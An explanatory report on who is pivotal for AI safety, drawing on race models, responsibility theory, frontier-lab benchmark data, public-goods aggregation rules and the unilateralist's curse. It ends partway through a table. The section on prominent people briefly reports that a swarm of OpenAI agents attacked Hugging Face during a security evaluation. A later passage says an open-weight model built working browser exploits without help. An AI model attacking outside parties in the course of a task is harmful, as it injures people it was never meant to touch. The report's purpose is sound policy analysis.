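# Pivotal actors in AI: how far a few labs, firms and states decide whether AI is developed safely

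## What makes an actor pivotal for AI safety?

In AI governance, a pivotal actor is a company, government or other party that could change how safe AI turns out to be for everyone by changing its own behaviour. The question of who is pivotal arises because a few companies train the most capable AI systems, and a few suppliers and governments can constrain them. The answer depends on the danger and on what everyone else is already doing. The biggest of these actors sometimes decide the outcome, but for some dangers a small, obscure developer matters as much as the market leader.

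### Frontier developers and training compute

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models that are among the most generally capable of their time. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the program turns inputs into useful outputs.

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviews the definitions of frontier AI in use and finds no agreed one. The definition adopted at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the moment. Because this definition is relative, a developer that stops improving its models drops out of the category as others advance.

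Lawmakers have mostly wanted a criterion they can measure, and have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses it for the capacity of a computing cluster.) The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is no longer in force (*Beyond Training*, 2026). California adopted the same figure in 2025. The text of its law, reproduced as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.

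Compute is a useful yardstick because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and outsiders who run or monitor the data centre may be able to check it, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out. The same report warns that compute predicts risk poorly, because it leaves out how a model reaches its users. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, since the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Developers can also stay under a threshold by designing models that do more of their computation while answering. *Beyond Training* estimates that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design may need only 10²⁴ in another that works this way. A compute threshold therefore identifies organisations that use as much training compute as frontier developers,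 but it doesn't establish whether their conduct decides whether AI is developed safely.

### Why rivals may take less care than all of them would prefer

Safety work takes time and money, and a rival that skips it can get ahead. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) model this with a simple game in which two developers race for a large prize. Each either takes precautions or skips them. Skipping them makes a developer faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

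Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast but brings a one-half chance of disaster. Suppose also that the prize is worth 100 per round of work to a careful developer that wins alone, ignoring the small earnings along the way. Two careful developers share the prize and get 50 each. A careless developer facing a careful one wins the whole prize sooner, which raises its value to 150 per round, but the risk of disaster halves that to 75. The careful rival gets nothing. Two careless developers share that 75 and get 37.5 each. Each developer therefore does better by skipping precautions, whether its rival is careful (75 against 50) or careless (37.5 against 0). Both skip them and get 37.5 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful.

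The trap exists only when the chance of disaster, *p*, falls within a certain range, which depends on the speed advantage, *s*. When *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is one third in the example, the two developers would both choose speed even if they could sign a binding contract. Above one third, two careful developers do better than two careless ones, but skipping precautions remains the better reply to a careful rival until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(2*s*), or two thirds. Between two thirds and 1 − 1/(3*s*), about 78 per cent, a developer sure of its rival's care would take care too, but one that thinks its rival equally likely to go either way would still skip them. Above 78 per cent, the risk of disaster is high enough that even the unsure developer would take care.

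That last result should worry anyone who is not a developer, because the game includes only the developers' own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider problem as a market failure, because many harms from AI fall on third parties and a company has little reason to pay to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Developers in a race can therefore take less care than they would like, and the level they would like may itself be lower than the public wants.

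People inside the industry also say that competition makes caution difficult. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about a race late in AI development that leaves no time for adequate precautions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They reasoned that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma. The employees' statement is some evidence of the pressure, since they see it first-hand. But companies also have an interest in believing that they cannot act alone, because it gives them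 an excuse to carry on.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always make companies careless, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all encourage care. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to build products on it. In this theoretical analysis, competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider, which is the frontier developer in this chain, is likely to invest too little because it bears the cost of making the model safe while others collect part of the benefit.

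### The counterfactual test

An actor is pivotal if a change in its behaviour, starting from what everyone is doing now, would change the collective safety outcome once the others have reacted.

Without the reactions, this is the old "but for" test of causation, which Chockler and Halpern (2004) illustrate with elections in *Responsibility and Blame*. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is critical, since any one of them could have reversed the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, no supporter is critical, even though their votes produced the victory. To cover such cases, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice becomes critical. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility,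 and Blame* (2014), a later restatement, concedes that this formula is "naive" and that a degree which halves with every further change sometimes fits intuition better.

The effect of one firm's pause in a race depends a good deal on how its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose shared risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has run ahead of safety research. To test whether one firm would gain by acting differently, they hold the rival's strategy fixed, but a strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation, so the rival's conduct can still change. If the leading firm stops and the rival's rule is to go at full speed whatever happens, the frontier stands still only until the rival overtakes the leader. If the rival's rule is to stop once it catches up, the frontier stays where it is for as long as both hold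 back. A pause by the trailing firm does not affect the frontier at first.

Other actors' reactions can also make things worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company with good safety practices leads rivals to adopt them, because recruits and customers start asking those rivals for the same practices. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that while the leading company has the most influence over rivals, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He has an obvious interest in claiming that the leader has the most influence, but anyone applying the test to Anthropic would have to count both effects.

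The test also requires a precisely defined outcome. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) discusses three factories that pollute lakes and kill the fish. One factory could have spared the fish in a particular lake by dumping its waste in another. None of the three could have ensured that the fish survived in every lake, so by the counterfactual standard none is responsible for the harm as a whole. A frontier developer may be in the same position. It can often prevent the misuse of its own model, but this doesn't change whether the misuse happens if a rival's model would work just as well.

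### Three developers

Suppose three developers hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a market, and a harm occurs if any one of them releases an unsafe system. The table shows who is pivotal in each situation, ignoring reactions for now.

| Developers releasing unsafe systems | Does the harm occur? | Who could change that alone? | Degree of responsibility of each unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Any of the three, by becoming unsafe | – |
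| One | Yes | The unsafe developer | 1 |
| Two | Yes | Nobody | 1/2 |
| Three | Yes | Nobody | 1/3 |

Market share does not determine whether a firm is pivotal. If the two larger firms are already safe, whether the harm occurs depends on the firm with 10 per cent of the market. If the two larger firms are both unsafe, the harm occurs even if the market leader reforms completely. Those two firms are then pivotal only as a pair, unless one firm's reform would lead the other to reform too, in which case the first to move is pivotal. Much of the argument about unilateral restraint in AI depends on whether one firm's reform would lead others to follow.

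In practice nobody knows for certain which developers are safe, so one can only estimate how likely a developer is to be pivotal. If the other two developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being safe, a developer's own choice decides the outcome 81 per cent of the time. If that chance is 50 per cent, the figure falls to 25 per cent. With nine rivals, each 90 per cent likely to be safe, it is about 39 per cent. A developer's care matters most when the others are careful too, so developers have less incentive to go first.

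The example depends on the rule that a single unsafe release is enough to cause the harm. If the harm grew with the number of users, the firm with 60 per cent would matter most. Individual efforts combine differently for different risks, and size matters for some of them.

Market power, the ability to set prices and terms, is also a separate concept. The firm with 60 per cent of the market may be able to dictate terms to its customers but have no control over the firm with 10 per cent. A company that makes a component all three firms need might be able to halt them all, even if it sells nothing to the public.

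Prominent people sometimes set events in motion, but their visibility can also make them seem more pivotal than they are. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that several chief executives called for a slowdown soon after. Coxon was not pivotal just because the resignation came before those calls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his call other than the resignation: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. If he would have published the same essay anyway, the resignation did not affect it. The attack also shows how much can happen out of public view, since it began inside a test environment and involved no product launch.

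### Who might be pivotal

Developers are the obvious candidates, but a developer's owners, managers and staff may want different things. The owners can replace the managers, and staff can refuse work, leave, or report what they see. The California law includes protections for whistleblowers.

Developers also depend on chip suppliers and on cloud providers, which rent out computing power in their data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using this dependence by allowing sales of the newest chips only to developers that submit to oversight. The 2023 US order had already imposed reporting requirements on cloud providers with very large clusters.

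Governments can compel companies to act and can also permit them to coordinate. Under Amodei's plan, rival companies would agree to limit the pace of progress, and he notes that some forms of such coordination are legally difficult without government support. But governments also compete with each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes "state-like actors" in its definition of an AI race. When the chief executives called for a slowdown, President Trump answered that he wanted to keep America's lead over China, and Beijing dismissed the appeal as fearmongering, according to TechRadar.

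Timing matters especially for developers of open-weight models, because they have most of their influence before release. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. As Axios noted, such models put advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. The developer's decision whether to publish may settle whether a dangerous capability spreads. Once others have copies, any further care the developer takes has little effect on those copies.

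### What a wrong answer costs

Skilled inspectors and political attention are both scarce. In the three-developer example, a regulator that spends all its effort on the two larger firms when both are already safe burdens them without preventing any harm. Regulating every company with an AI product would reach the dangerous one, but it would also burden many that could never have caused the harm.

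Cimpeanu and colleagues found in simulations that making a few well-connected developers act safely often moves the whole population towards safety, so a regulator could concentrate on those few. The result depends on who influences whom, and they acknowledge that nobody can be sure of this among real developers.

In its frontier AI law, California's legislature placed the heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It conceded in the same findings, according to AGORA's copy of the law, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. It therefore told the state's Department of Technology to reconsider every year, starting by January 2027, whom the definitions should cover.

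## How few developers are at the frontier, and will it stay that way?

Since March 2023, the most capable AI model has always come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But in the summer of 2026, five more companies in the United States and China were within about six months of the leader. How long a few companies will keep leading with others close behind depends on whether the cost of staying ahead rises faster than the cost of catching up falls.

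### The record-holders

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

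Epoch AI publishes the scores and release dates behind the index. By 1 September 2026, 18 models had beaten every earlier score, counting only the best model released each day.

| Company | Record-setting models | Days with the top model | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 1,020 | 81% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 16% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 3% |

Counting records favors companies that release often, so time spent in front is the better measure. OpenAI dominated the period by both measures. Including runners-up released on the same day would raise OpenAI's total to 18 records and leave the other two companies' totals unchanged.

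Some of these leads are too small to be certain. Claude Fable 5, the leader in that summer's data, scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. xAI may have been a fourth record-holder, since its Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record in July 2025.

GPT-4 led for about a year. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder, a news site, counted 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The lead passed from one company to another in only nine of those changes, and in many of the others OpenAI replaced its own model.

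No new developer reached the frontier during the autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the record in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in November, with 174 points to Astra's 169. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models later that month, the two in the title topped the index. Google was close behind, at least on a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, where Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to come first, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

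### Computing power

Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the US and about 10 per cent is in China. These figures describe where the chips are, but a developer can rent chips in a country where it isn't based.

More computing power does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored about three points higher. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

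### Safety research

The leading developers also produce much of the safety research that others cite. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, each with at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. For most comparisons, they split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

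Before that adjustment, the universities had 795 of the safety papers and the companies 383. Citations point the other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. The pattern is similar for generative AI research as a whole, where the adjusted totals are:

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
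| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Stanford (the most-cited university) | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The sample covers only eleven prominent institutions and leaves out independent non-profits, government institutes and every university outside the United States, so it doesn't show what share of the world's safety research the companies produce. Citations also measure attention, and researchers have good reason to cite papers about widely used products. However, the data mistakenly omit about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which understates the companies' citation count.

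If the finding is roughly right, these companies influence which dangers get studied as well as how safe their own models are. Only 4 per cent of the company papers dealt with risks in actual use, such as misinformation or errors in medicine and finance. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6 per cent, but they published 53 papers on misinformation, compared with 8 from the companies.

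Developers behind the frontier can use a safety method once its inventor publishes it. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. If the decline continues, safety knowledge could become more concentrated than the ability to build frontier models.

### How far behind the others are

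The next table gives each developer's best score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The last column converts the gap into time at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | under 1 month |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 months |
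| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 months |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 months |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9 months |

After Z.ai the field thins out. Mistral, the leading French developer, was about 17 months behind.

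These positions change. Google's entry comes from its cheaper Flash line, and by October its Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Meta was one point behind the leader in July 2024, more than 11 points behind by April 2025, and within 6 points a year later. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, so money evidently doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier.

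*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed models, whose weights stay private, by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months.

The two parts of that estimate are slightly inconsistent, since at 14 points a year the leaders need almost seven months to gain 8 points. This is probably because the top score rises in jumps. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151 when it came out in April 2026. A closed model had first passed 151 five months earlier, but had overshot it, and by April the best closed model was 7.5 points ahead. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind, counting from when a closed model first passed its score, but more than six months behind if we convert the 7.5-point gap to time at 14 points a year.

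The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to the benchmarks, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model did about as well on cybersecurity tests as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. The index also leaves out anything the leaders have built but not yet released.

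The followers haven't been catching up lately either. DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 came out in January 2025, only five weeks after a closed model first passed R1's score. None of the followers in the table was that close in the summer of 2026. Progress has also sped up, so a month's lag now means a larger gap in capability than it did in 2023.

But a model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same approach failed against Chrome.

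### Why so few set records when so many are close

To set a record, a developer must beat the best model in the world on the day of release. Kimi K3 would have set one in February 2026, but it came out in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic already had seven better models between them. A list of record-holders therefore leaves out companies that always stay four months behind, however many there are.

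A list of records therefore measures who gets there first. It is the right list for a question about who will first build some new and dangerous capability. For a question about how many companies will have that capability half a year later, it is badly misleading. Anthropic's chief executive takes the broader view when he writes of "a sizable number of actors" who can build powerful AI, although his own company was at the top of the index that month. (Amodei was arguing that it matters how each of them builds it.)

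In a simple model, a follower's lag depends on the ratio of the leader's budget to its own and on how fast costs fall. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of *c* each year as methods improve, the leader's budget is *r* times the follower's, and neither budget grows, the follower can afford the leader's current level after log *r* / log *c* years. If costs fall tenfold a year, a follower with half the leader's budget is between three and four months behind, one with a tenth is a year behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind.

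In this calculation, better methods shorten the lag but never remove it, because the leader uses them too. If costs keep falling at the same rate, the lag grows only when the gap in budgets grows. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same methods, and much of the debate about the frontier's future is over whether that will stay true.

### What could widen the gap

The cost of training is the most obvious reason frontier development might concentrate among fewer developers. Frontier training compute doubles about every six months, or grows roughly fourfold a year, while Bogaart and colleagues found that the amount of computing capacity added worldwide each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually. If both trends continued, the share of each year's new capacity needed for a frontier training run would rise by 60 per cent a year, and fewer and fewer developers could afford one.

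Leading developers can pay for part of this out of sales. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #190*). A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for the next model. A financial crash would not necessarily break this cycle. Wheeler (2026, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*) compares AI to the railroads and warns that the dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust unless regulators act first.

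AI's growing role in AI research could matter more than money. If the best model speeds up building the next one, the developer that has it first improves fastest. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had already been using the model internally.

Followers can buy access to a model once it is on sale, so the leader has an exclusive advantage only while it keeps the model to itself. That could still be decisive if a few months of private use produced as much progress as a year of ordinary research, but there is little evidence for this so far. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, and Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's contribution to research as something that could accelerate progress, but they caution that the score is a single data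 point.

### What helps the followers

AI capabilities get cheaper very quickly once someone has shown that they are possible. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology ever did. The compute needed to train a model to a given level seems to be falling quickly too. Eight months after GPT-5 came out, DeepSeek's V4-Pro came within half a point of its score with about a seventh of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates.

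Some of that saving may come from distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation helps a follower far more than a leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It also does much more to help a follower catch up than to help it overtake. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, so the leaders evidently think it harms them.

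Published weights help even more directly, because a company can start from someone else's finished model. Microsoft built Microsoft-Decision-1 on a small open-weight model from Alibaba, according to thezvi. Newcomers can also get fairly close to the frontier. In July 2026, the first models from Thinking Machines to appear in Epoch's table reached the level GPT-5 had set 11 months earlier.

But followers get this help only while somebody chooses to give it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's new flagship, Qwen4-Max, alongside models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as available only through the developer's own service. If the best followers keep their strongest models private, the companies further back will have less to build on.

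For now, these forces seem enough to keep several followers within a year of the frontier, though they have not put any of them ahead. The leaders would pull away if the gap in budgets grew faster than methods spread, or if AI research came to depend on models that only their developers could use.

### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four scenarios without predicting which will happen. They differ in how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz is a policy adviser who wants a less concentrated industry, and he is mainly interested in who will profit, especially in Europe. The last column below adds what each scenario would mean for the number of leading developers.

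| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many, as more companies catch up |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large ones with similar models |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Low | Many in total, but perhaps few in each field |
| Big AI | No | High | A few, and possibly fewer with each generation |

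In the Generic AI scenario, models become like off-patent medicines, and there would hardly be a frontier for a few companies to control. In Brent Crude AI, models, like oil, are much the same whoever sells them but expensive to produce. In Specialized Frontiers, developers compete separately in fields where private data or close industry ties give one of them a lasting advantage. In Big AI, each generation of models needs more computing power, data and money than the last, and only the richest companies can keep up.

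The evidence from 2026 fits none of these neatly. The short list of record-holders looks like Big AI, while the cluster of companies about five months behind looks more like Brent Crude. There are faint signs of specialisation. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found Astra ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, 167 to 164. But both are general-purpose models from companies at the top of the overall index, so this is not yet a world of niche leaders. Falling prices point towards Generic AI, although the price of last year's capability is a poor guide to the cost of being first to next year's.

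Gahntz argues that only the Big AI scenario would justify the very high valuations of frontier developers. Their investors are in effect betting that the industry will stay concentrated. This gives the companies money to pursue that outcome, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed. He also finds that suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, so an industry with many developers could still depend on a few suppliers.

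Big AI and Brent Crude AI would both leave only a few leading developers. If one developer decided to stop, its customers in Big AI might be unable to get the same capability elsewhere, at least for a while, whereas in Brent Crude AI they could switch to a competitor's nearly identical model.

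## For which risks do a few actors decide the outcome?

A few companies can decide the outcome when only they can cause a harm, as with accidents involving the newest AI systems. They can also decide it when one of them can supply a remedy that everyone can use, as with safety research. They have much less control over the misuse of models that anyone can download, because a single careless publisher can make it possible.

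### How individual care adds up

An aggregation rule describes how individual efforts combine into a collective result. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared three such rules for public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who provides them. Under summation, the result is the total of everyone's efforts. Under the weakest-link rule only the smallest effort counts, and under the best-shot rule only the largest.

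Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city under attack. The strength of the city wall may depend on the total work its builders put in. If instead the wall's lowest point decides whether the city falls, the laziest builder matters most. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one hard-working builder can protect everybody.

A simple version of Varian's model shows how much the rule matters. Let the chance that nothing goes wrong be 1 − e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the effort that counts under the rule, so each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. A developer acting alone will stop adding effort when the chance of safety reaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *v* is what safety is worth to it and *c* is what a unit of effort costs it. Suppose safety is worth ten times the cost of a unit of effort to developer A, twice the cost to B and 1.25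 times the cost to C. Acting alone, A would stop at 90 per cent, B at 50 per cent and C at 20 per cent.

| Rule | Chance of safety with A and B | With A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 90% | 90% |
| Best shot | 90% | 90% |
| Weakest link | 50% at most | 20% at most |

Under summation and best shot, A makes all the effort and the others free-ride, meaning that they benefit without contributing. Under the weakest-link rule, A gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful developer. The result could be worse than the table shows, because a developer that expects little care from the others will take little care itself.

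Hirshleifer found that people fall short of the ideal least under the weakest-link rule, more under summation and most under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free-ride on others' efforts, because anyone who slacks lowers the result for themselves too. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) found the predicted pattern, with the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

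That would be reassuring for AI if developers were much alike, because in Varian's model identical participants under the weakest-link rule choose the level that is best for them all. But A and B differ. If effort costs each of them 1 per unit, and safety is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, the best level for the two together is 83 per cent, whereas they reach only 50 per cent. A would gain more from the improvement than B would lose, so it could pay B to take more care. But B could then drive a hard bargain, since a member whose cooperation is indispensable can hold out for bribes, as Olson (1965) pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action*.

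The rule also affects which parties the law has to hold responsible. Varian shows that under summation it is enough to hold one party liable for the damage, the one that can prevent a failure most cheaply. Under weakest link, a court has to hold every party to a standard of care.

Real risks often fall somewhere between these rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) covers "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases, of which Hirshleifer's are the extremes.

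### Which rule fits which danger

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. For the newest systems this is a weakest-link risk, because one careless developer is enough to cause it, as in the earlier example of three developers. So far only a few developers have such systems, and those further behind can neither cause nor prevent this accident.

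Pressure to race is closer to summation, because each developer that speeds up adds to the pressure on the rest, though a rival two months behind adds more than one two years behind. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave, on average, a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Nobody can yet check this estimate against experience.

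*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes race pressure from free-riding. A free rider leaves safety work to others because it expects to benefit anyway, whereas a company under race pressure neglects the work because it would slow the company down. A leading company can relieve some of the pressure by slowing down. An agreement to stop racing is more fragile, because any serious contender can spoil it. If each contender independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent with three contenders and 35 per cent with ten.

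Safety research comes closest to a "best-shot" problem, in which the most successful single effort determines the outcome. If one company finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users and publishes it, everyone can use the method, and the second-best one adds little.

### Who pays for safety research?

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to make paying its whole cost worthwhile. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save the AI industry $1 billion in accident costs. A company that gets 30 per cent of the savings gains $300 million, so it has reason to fund the project even if no other company contributes. If 20 companies each got 5 per cent, each would gain only $50 million and none would fund the project alone.

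In what Olson called an intermediate group, no member gains enough from a shared benefit to pay for it alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether others contribute. Such a group may get the benefit, but only if its members coordinate. Frontier developers are probably a privileged group for cheap research, meaning that at least one of them gains enough to fund it alone, and an intermediate group for expensive research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds that a few members may together gain enough to pay for everyone, but each of them then has a reason to leave the paying to the others.

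Even a privileged group usually supplies too little. If a second project also cost $100 million but saved the industry $250 million, the company with 30 per cent would turn it down, because its $75 million share of the savings would be less than the cost. Olson also observed that the largest member tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He accepted that every member might hold back, believing another would pay, but doubted that they would all keep making this mistake.

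The biggest AI companies have an extra reason to care about their rivals' safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that a single disaster, an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, could make the public lose trust in all frontier firms. A company with a large market share would have a lot to lose, so it may benefit from sharing its safety methods freely. But a useful method can also help a rival compete, which may explain the apparent fall in published safety research mentioned earlier.

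One company can discover a safety method for everyone, but publishing it does not make other developers use it. Where a single careless developer can cause the harm, the level of safety still depends on the developer that ignores the method.

### Published weights and the unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for the group, but they judge the step separately and make errors. If the step is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value takes it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin brought some in, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

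If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the harm equals one standard deviation of people's errors, which puts *p* at about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody goes ahead is then about 50 per cent with four people and 75 per cent with eight.

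Publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits this description well, since it hardly matters afterwards who published them. If eight developers have equally dangerous models and the largest rules out publishing its own, the chance that any are published falls only from 75 to 70 per cent. This calculation assumes that the developers are unselfish, and a company that expected to profit from publishing would be more likely to do it.

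Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should require stronger evidence before acting when more people are able to act. Anyone about to act alone should consider that they may be the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate of the step's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. This works if all four follow the advice, but a fifth person who ignores it can undo much of the benefit.

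*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to Bostrom and colleagues, says they concede that history does not bear out their advice to conform. That is a good reason not to treat every lone decision as reckless. The curse applies only when a step is harmful. If many people are able to take a beneficial step, it is more likely that someone will. The curse is therefore a reason for caution about weights with dangerous capabilities, but gives little reason to oppose open-weight models in general.

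### Fifty developers

The same formula works for accidents if *p* is a developer's chance of causing a disaster over some period. Suppose there are 50 developers with independent risks, and five of them are leaders. The percentages below are invented. In the even case, every developer has a 2 per cent risk. In the concentrated case, each leader has a 10 per cent risk and each of the other 45 has a 0.1 per cent risk.

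| Chance of at least one disaster | Even risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 63.6% | 43.6% |
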